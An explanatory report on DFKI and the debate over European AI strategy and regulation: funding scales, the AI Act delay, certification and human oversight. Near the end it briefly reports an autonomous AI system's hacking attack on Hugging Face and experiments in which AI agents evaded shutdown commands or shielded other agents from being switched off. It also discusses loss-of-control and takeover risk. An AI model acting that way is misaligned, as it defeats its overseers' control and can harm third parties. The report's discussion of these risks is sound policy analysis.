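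ELLIS as a whole, however, is still a network. Its new unit in North Rhine-Westphalia began joint work with eight institutions in October 2026, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *ELLIS Unit NRW Scientific Kick-off* (2026) and Winter's *ELLIS Unit NRW Launches Scientific Collaboration at Kick-off Event* (2026). Selecting better people does not by itself give them a common budget or a very large computer, so ELLIS does not solve the problem of scale any more than CLAIRE did. It is probably the stronger answer to the loss of talent, and one could check this by tracking where its doctoral students go to work.

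### One large laboratory or a few large computing centres

CFG, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to put far more money in one place. Its *CERN for AI* proposes a single centre for researchers, with one to five separate computing sites. Its *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30 to 35 billion for the first three years. CFG's *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* compares this with about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme.

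| Organisation or plan | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE, actual funding 2018–2021 | €2.7 million | under €1 million |
| Southwest X, first five years | over €20 million | over €4 million |
| DFKI, total output in 2025 (all sites) | €93.8 million | €93.8 million |
| RAISE | €107 million | depends on the calls |
| CLAIRE as proposed in 2018 | about €10 billion | up to €1 billion |
| CFG's proposed laboratory | €30–35 billion | €10–12 billion |

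CFG's laboratory would cost more than a hundred times as much per year as all of DFKI. Even the hub and network that CLAIRE proposed would have had only about a tenth of the laboratory's annual budget. CFG supports the idea and the figure is its own estimate, but that estimate would have to be far too high for a programme the size of RAISE to be able to pay for a leading developer.

Besides money, another argument for concentration is that training a leading language model is hard to divide among laboratories. Some work divides easily. Participants in the Human Genome Project shared out parts of the genome, and Slusallek's partners could each model one part of a driving scene. But a team training a leading language model has to make thousands of interdependent decisions about data, software and network design, and then run the result on one very large set of computers. DFKI and Inria have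 thousands of staff between them, but they are spread across 29 departments and nearly 200 project teams.

In 2018 Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek thought AI had less need of a single large facility than physics did. This now looks wrong for leading general models, although the computing centre they planned would have partly met that need.

In February 2025, Slusallek and three colleagues argued in DFKI's *AI Action Summit* that simply scaling up generative models had fundamental limits and that Europe should back hybrid AI, which DFKI already researches. If they are right, a federation could compete with much less computing power. But the leading companies got ahead mainly by training ever larger models on ever more data, so DFKI would need to show a hybrid system that beats one of these models on a task people care about.

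It is harder to say whether a public laboratory could build a leading model, because no European government has paid for a serious attempt. Public pay scales and slow procurement would be handicaps. CFG proposes a joint undertaking, a legal form for partnerships under EU law, because it thinks this could combine public control with the speed of a start-up. Agreeing on a location may be a bigger obstacle than any technical one, because most governments would have to accept that the laboratory would go to another country.

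Large computing centres are politically easier because many universities and companies can use the same machines, and governments don't have to bet on one team. By early 2025 the Commission had announced seven AI facilities with $10 billion from the EU and member states, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. The Commission now also plans much larger "gigafactories". In October 2026 the German government announced a deal with Nvidia, the American chip maker, reportedly worth several hundred million euros.

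*Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026) describes the German government's cooperation with Nvidia as sensible but no replacement for European hardware and software. Hoos was one of the five researchers consulted. Their caution seems right, because although more chips would help almost every AI group in Germany, someone still has to decide which large project gets them and for how long.

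### Building applications on foreign models

Europe could also leave the most expensive models to others and concentrate on using them well. Thomas Saueressig, a board member at the software company SAP, argues in an interview that Europe can succeed worldwide in industrial AI because it has the factories, data and expertise (Reeves, 2026, *Europe should focus on industrial AI, SAP says*). SAP sells business software, so it has a commercial interest in this strategy, but Glauner and colleagues also see Europe's best chances in specific applications.

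The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* argues that no region can afford a domestic version of every technology, and that a country can be independent enough if it has a choice of suppliers and something they need in return. On this view, €30 billion spent on a European laboratory might provide less security than the same sum spent on industries that others depend on.

A foreign supplier could raise its prices, restrict access or start selling the same application itself. Switching suppliers does not help if they all face the same government order or have the same commercial reasons to restrict access. An open model that European firms can run themselves, such as Soofi, would limit the damage even if it were clearly weaker than the best models.

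This strategy is closer to DFKI's present work than the talk of a "CERN for AI" suggests. The Project Factory is meant to produce prototypes for industry, health and mobility, and Southwest X to produce companies. Neither requires Europe to build the strongest model. A federation is reasonable for these purposes, since a hospital project in Saarbrücken and a robotics project in France don't need the same team or the same computer.

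DFKI may face competition as the organiser of such work. On 3 December 2026, eight large European companies agreed in Paris to cooperate on AI, according to Euronews' *Macron startet Europas Offensive gegen USA und China im KI-Wettlauf* (2026). The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, DFKI's neighbour on the Saarbrücken campus, has looked beyond Europe for a partner and will set up a joint centre with Stanford University to study AI that works with images and other kinds of data, according to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Stanford Center to be established*.

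## What DFKI's leaders argue in German AI policy, and who disagrees

Whether Europe builds its own AI or buys it from abroad depends partly on what governments fund and what they forbid. DFKI's leaders try to influence both, mostly by advising ministries and much less by campaigning for or against particular laws.

### How DFKI reaches politicians

DFKI reports regularly to the BMFTR, the federal research ministry. According to its entry in the Lobbyregister, it also keeps in touch with federal ministries at all levels and briefs them as needed on legal, ethical and social questions about AI.

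Krüger probably has the widest reach. In 2025 he led the scientific committee of the six German AI competence centres. The federal government also chose him to represent Germany among the 96 experts behind an international report on the safety of advanced AI, which the British government started in 2023. The OECD appears to have consulted him and Helmut Ditzer, DFKI's other managing director, for its review of German AI policy.

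DFKI names seven people who represent its interests to parliament and the federal government: Krüger, Slusallek, Wahlster, Ditzer and three other senior scientists. It reported that their lobbying in 2025 took 0.10 of a full-time post, or about 22 working days (roughly three per person), and cost between €10,001 and €20,000. DFKI registered no specific legislative proposal, while the BVDW, a trade association for the digital economy, registered one on changes to the EU's AI Act (Lobbyregister, *Anpassung der KI-Verordnung im Rahmen des Digital Omnibus für mehr Praxistauglichkeit*, 2026).

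There is no particular reason to doubt DFKI's figures, but they leave out much of its influence. The register covers contacts with the Bundestag and the federal government, but not with Brussels or Saarland's government. It is also hard to call it lobbying when Krüger works on a report at the government's request. DFKI belongs to 65 organisations, including the European telecommunications standards body ETSI and a committee of the German standards institute DIN. Technical standards often determine what a law means in practice, such as how a company must show that its system is accurate enough, but work on a standard is not a legislative proposal.

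DFKI and Inria want the planned French-German Center to include a think tank that studies the social impact of AI and advises politicians and companies on regulation, ethics and standards. This would give DFKI another way to advise on policy, including rules that create demand for its own research on testing, so the think tank should disclose who pays for each study.

### The AI Act and its delay

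The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams or assessing loan applications. Companies were due to comply with these rules from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving them until December 2027, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). The EU institutions reached a political agreement on the AI part of the package on 7 May 2026, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

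Krüger's clearest statement on the Act dates from the drafting stage, when he said that the regulation could make Europe a global pioneer but must not stifle innovation (Visser, 2022, *Antonio Krüger*). In January 2025 he said that Germany and Europe should invest more in safety technology and support innovation, rather than try to contain risks through regulation alone. DFKI would be an obvious candidate for the extra investment.

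It is hard to find any statement by Krüger on the delay or by Slusallek on the Act in general, though either may have spoken about it at a hearing or a conference.

Wahlster was a member of the federal Data Ethics Commission, which recommended in 2019 that the state grade algorithmic systems by the harm they could do, from no special rules for the least harmful to a ban on the most harmful. The AI Act takes a similar approach. He also led the work on Germany's first standardisation roadmap for AI, which DIN and its electrical engineering counterpart DKE published in 2020. Both documents were joint work, so they do not show his personal views on the delay or on digital sovereignty.

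Some DFKI researchers view the EU AI Act more positively than a company worried about red tape would. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act* (Merget, Maftei and Meyer-Vitali, 2025) describes the EU as a potential global standard-setter. The paper is a market analysis for a task force of a European data and AI association, so it is not an official DFKI position either.

### Digital sovereignty

Krüger says much more about digital sovereignty, the ability to build and control key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. *Making Germany AI-proof in the years to come*, his December 2023 article for the Social Democrats' business forum, argued that Germany had to use AI widely without giving up its sovereignty. He warned against counting on supply chains for computing equipment to stay stable and against following only the methods prominent in the media. He wanted a few "big-bet" projects,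 with public support, in which large groups of scientists and companies would work for years towards one ambitious goal.

In November 2025 he said that people should be able to rely on AI as they rely on electronic calculators. He added that Europe had the research networks for this and, with the gigafactories, the computing infrastructure, although the gigafactories were still only planned. When he signed the agreement with Inria in June 2026, he said the two institutes were "moving beyond mere declarations of intent", although the agreement had no published budget.

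The company's own position is more general. Krüger and Slusallek both attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. DFKI's press release, partly reprinted in CERTAIN's *Trusted AI at AI Action Summit in Paris*, contrasts a European "third path" of excellence, collaboration and openness with largely unregulated innovation in the United States and a centralised model in China. Openness alone hardly sets Europe apart, since Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models.

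### Severe risks and the 2023 call for a pause

The safety report that Krüger worked on covers many risks, including crime, bias and a possible loss of human control, which it treats as controversial. Krüger ranked faulty systems first. In DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says that AI that does not work as intended could gradually influence society once it is part of everyday life. He thinks hybrid AI, which DFKI already researches, could be more reliable.

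BR24, the Bavarian broadcaster's news service, asked him in an interview whether AI was killing our future. Saarland University's *KI übernehmen Sie* (2025) reports that he said no, then remarked on how much economic value AI could create in Europe. That value is a reason to want AI, but it has little bearing on how dangerous AI is.

In *Trusted AI in Deutschland*, a set of slides for a CLAIRE event, Slusallek (2021) wrote that AI systems "literally build themselves". No programmer's intention stands behind what they learn, and nobody can guarantee what they have learned or how well they will perform. Researchers who fear a loss of control start from much the same observation. Slusallek concludes that engineers have to provide guarantees first. "Only on the basis of guarantees can we meaningfully discuss their ethics," he says in Hannover Messe's *On the trail of Isaac Asimov*.

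In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Holger Hoos, who had founded CLAIRE with Slusallek, signed it. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he explains that he wanted time to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules they needed. Urs Gasser, a governance researcher at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), thought the letter distracted from more important questions, and he favoured a technical inspection agency for AI, according to TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023).

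Public statements by Krüger, Slusallek or Wahlster about the letter are hard to find. Krüger mentions neither the pause nor the AI Act in his December 2023 article. His emphasis on reliability and standards in other statements suggests that he is closer to Gasser than to Hoos on this question.

### How DFKI wants to make AI trustworthy

DFKI launched CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, in September 2023. It is an open consortium of scientists, companies, public bodies and civil society groups. Its members want to develop testing and certification procedures for AI and, according to DFKI's *CERTAIN*, to define trust labels and set certification requirements with industry and standards bodies. CERTAIN (2025) says that guarantees should be part of a system's design, not only the result of a final test. idw reported that Jürgen Barke, Saarland's innovation minister, hoped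 at the launch that the state could become the focal point of trusted AI research in Europe.

DFKI's page for *ToCertain*, a preparatory project, calls the current state of research and application "still very inadequate" when it comes to guarantees, although industry is asking for them. A related initiative, MISSION KI, works on certification, with particular attention to medium-sized companies.

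Human oversight is one of CERTAIN's more concrete subjects. The AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, but a person who clicks "approve" all day is not overseeing much. Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a study that DFKI cites, set out four conditions for effective oversight. An assessor could apply them to a bank clerk who checks a program's decisions on loans:

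1. The clerk needs enough power over the outcome. The assessor checks whether she can overrule the program before the bank sends the rejection letter.
2. She has to know enough about the case and the program to recognise a bad decision. An explanation such as "rejected because of two missed payments" helps if it is accurate and she can look up the payments.
3. She needs the self-control to act on what she knows. Fatigue or an impossible workload can prevent this.
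4. Her intentions have to fit the task. A bonus for the number of files she closes would work against careful checking.

The assessor could then put some deliberately wrong decisions in her queue and count how many she catches. This would turn a philosophical definition into a measurement the bank could repeat after every update. Oversight of an AI agent that takes thousands of small steps is harder to test this way, because the second condition fails when no person can follow those steps. Baum and others discussed oversight of future agents at a workshop in Paris in February 2026. According to DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, researchers from DFKI and CERTAIN also presented GRACE there, a design for keeping autonomous agents within moral rules.

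DFKI is also a member of the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that started in 2025. The association publishes open-source guidelines and tools for engineers, which build on the French research programme Confiance.ai. *European Trustworthy AI Association*, a profile on the networking site b2match, says that industrial users have validated these guidelines and tools in areas such as autonomous systems and predictive maintenance. Such tools can help a manufacturer build a safer product, but using them is not the same as having the product certified by an independent tester.

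CERTAIN offers guarantees for specific uses. That suits loan software or a factory machine, where one can say fairly exactly what the system should do. It is much less clear what a certificate should cover for a model that people can use for almost anything.

### The case for binding limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of powerful models, partly because of a hacking attack by an autonomous AI system on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He wants outside teams to have broad access to the leading American companies' development and testing, and democracies to agree on common rules. He also wants governments to coordinate the pace of development worldwide, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and possibly halt development if serious risks appear. OpenAI and Google agreed with many of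 his points.

*Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig et al., 2026) assesses the proposal for German journalists. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads an AI safety group at the University of Stuttgart, thinks the direction is right because safety tests take time and the technology is outpacing them. But he considers a sudden takeover unlikely and calls a 10 percent estimate of the risk of human extinction false precision. He expects people to lose control gradually, by handing more and more decisions to systems whose outputs nobody checks individually.

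Hagendorff also doubts that Amodei's plan would work, because it depends on the United States extending its lead over China, and an arms race is hard to reconcile with a joint slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further than either. He believes humanity will cross a threshold if companies automate AI research as planned, and he wants to "essentially" shut down AI development, according to n-tv's *Ex-OpenAI-Forscher fordert Stopp der KI-Entwicklung* (2026).

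Krüger and Hagendorff agree that the harm could build up gradually without society noticing. But Krüger would respond mainly with better technology, which takes years to develop, and companies would continue to release stronger models in the meantime. Certifying products also does not help when a model causes damage during development, before anyone has tried to sell it.

### The case for fewer rules

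Thomas Jarzombek, state secretary in the federal digital ministry, warned in September 2026 that Europe focused too much on regulation and was falling behind the United States and China, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Staatssekretär* (2026). His minister, Karsten Wildberger, rejects rules that would stop a company from developing a product. But he also wants strict safety tests before an AI system reaches the market, according to osna.fm's *German Minister Calls for Tech Freedom, Warning Against Premature AI Regulation*. DFKI's work on testing fits this position well.

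Business associations make a more practical argument. A small company has to pay lawyers and testers before it has earned anything, while a large American competitor can spread the same cost over millions of customers. A machine builder may have to prove the same thing twice, under machinery law and under the AI Act. Companies also struggle to plan when deadlines move. Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026), writing for the industry federation BDI, wanted the EU to settle the new timetable separately and warned that the omnibus could add complexity unless legislators adjusted it.

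KI Bundesverband (2025), the AI companies' association that leads the Soofi consortium, welcomed later deadlines and less paperwork. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, calls the May 2026 agreement a good signal because it avoids double testing in mechanical engineering, and wants the same relief for medical devices and radio equipment (*EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*).

These are reasonable complaints about duplicate work, and removing a second test of the same feature need not make anyone less safe. They are a weaker argument against limits on the most powerful models, which very few German companies are trying to build. The politics are also unsettled. The Bundestag debated AI regulation in September 2026 at the request of the Greens, and speakers from several parliamentary groups thanked the party for it, according to Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026).

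### Timing, costs and the limits of testing

Much of this disagreement depends on how soon very capable AI will arrive. If it is decades away, Krüger's focus on everyday faults makes sense, and Europe can improve its standards gradually. Events since his January 2025 statement, including the attack on Hugging Face, have strengthened the other side. By September 2026 the heads of leading companies were also discussing limits on self-improving AI as a matter for current policy, though they have an interest in making their products sound powerful.

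Delaying the high-risk duties would have little effect on this, because they mostly concern particular uses such as loans and exams. Since August 2025, a separate part of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. It does not provide for the kind of coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants.

The evidence on cost is poor. MyBusinessFuture's *EU Digital Omnibus in Trilogue* (2026) cites expected savings of €6 billion by 2029, but that figure covers the whole digital package, which also changes other laws. It amounts to less than €200 for each of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. Firms differ widely from this average, since most will never develop a high-risk system and a few start-ups might spend a good part of their budget on one. Better evidence would show what companies pay for an assessment and how many give up a product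 because of it.

Some of the best evidence against relying on a single certificate comes from DFKI itself. Researchers at its Darmstadt site found that a language model's answers to safety-critical questions could differ seriously between languages, so a model that passes a test in English may fail it in German. Hagendorff and colleagues also point to experiments in which AI agents evaded shutdown commands or protected other agents from being switched off. Tests can reveal such behaviour and are worth running, but a clean result covers only the situations tested.

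Stronger guarantees need mathematical proof or a design that makes certain actions impossible. Engineers can sometimes provide this for a small component, but nobody has done it for a large language model as a whole. Independent testing also needs trained people. Hagendorff says Germany has no professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense and trains hardly anyone who could examine these models. DFKI already has researchers in related fields in Saarbrücken, and teaching more people to examine models would probably achieve more than another trust label.
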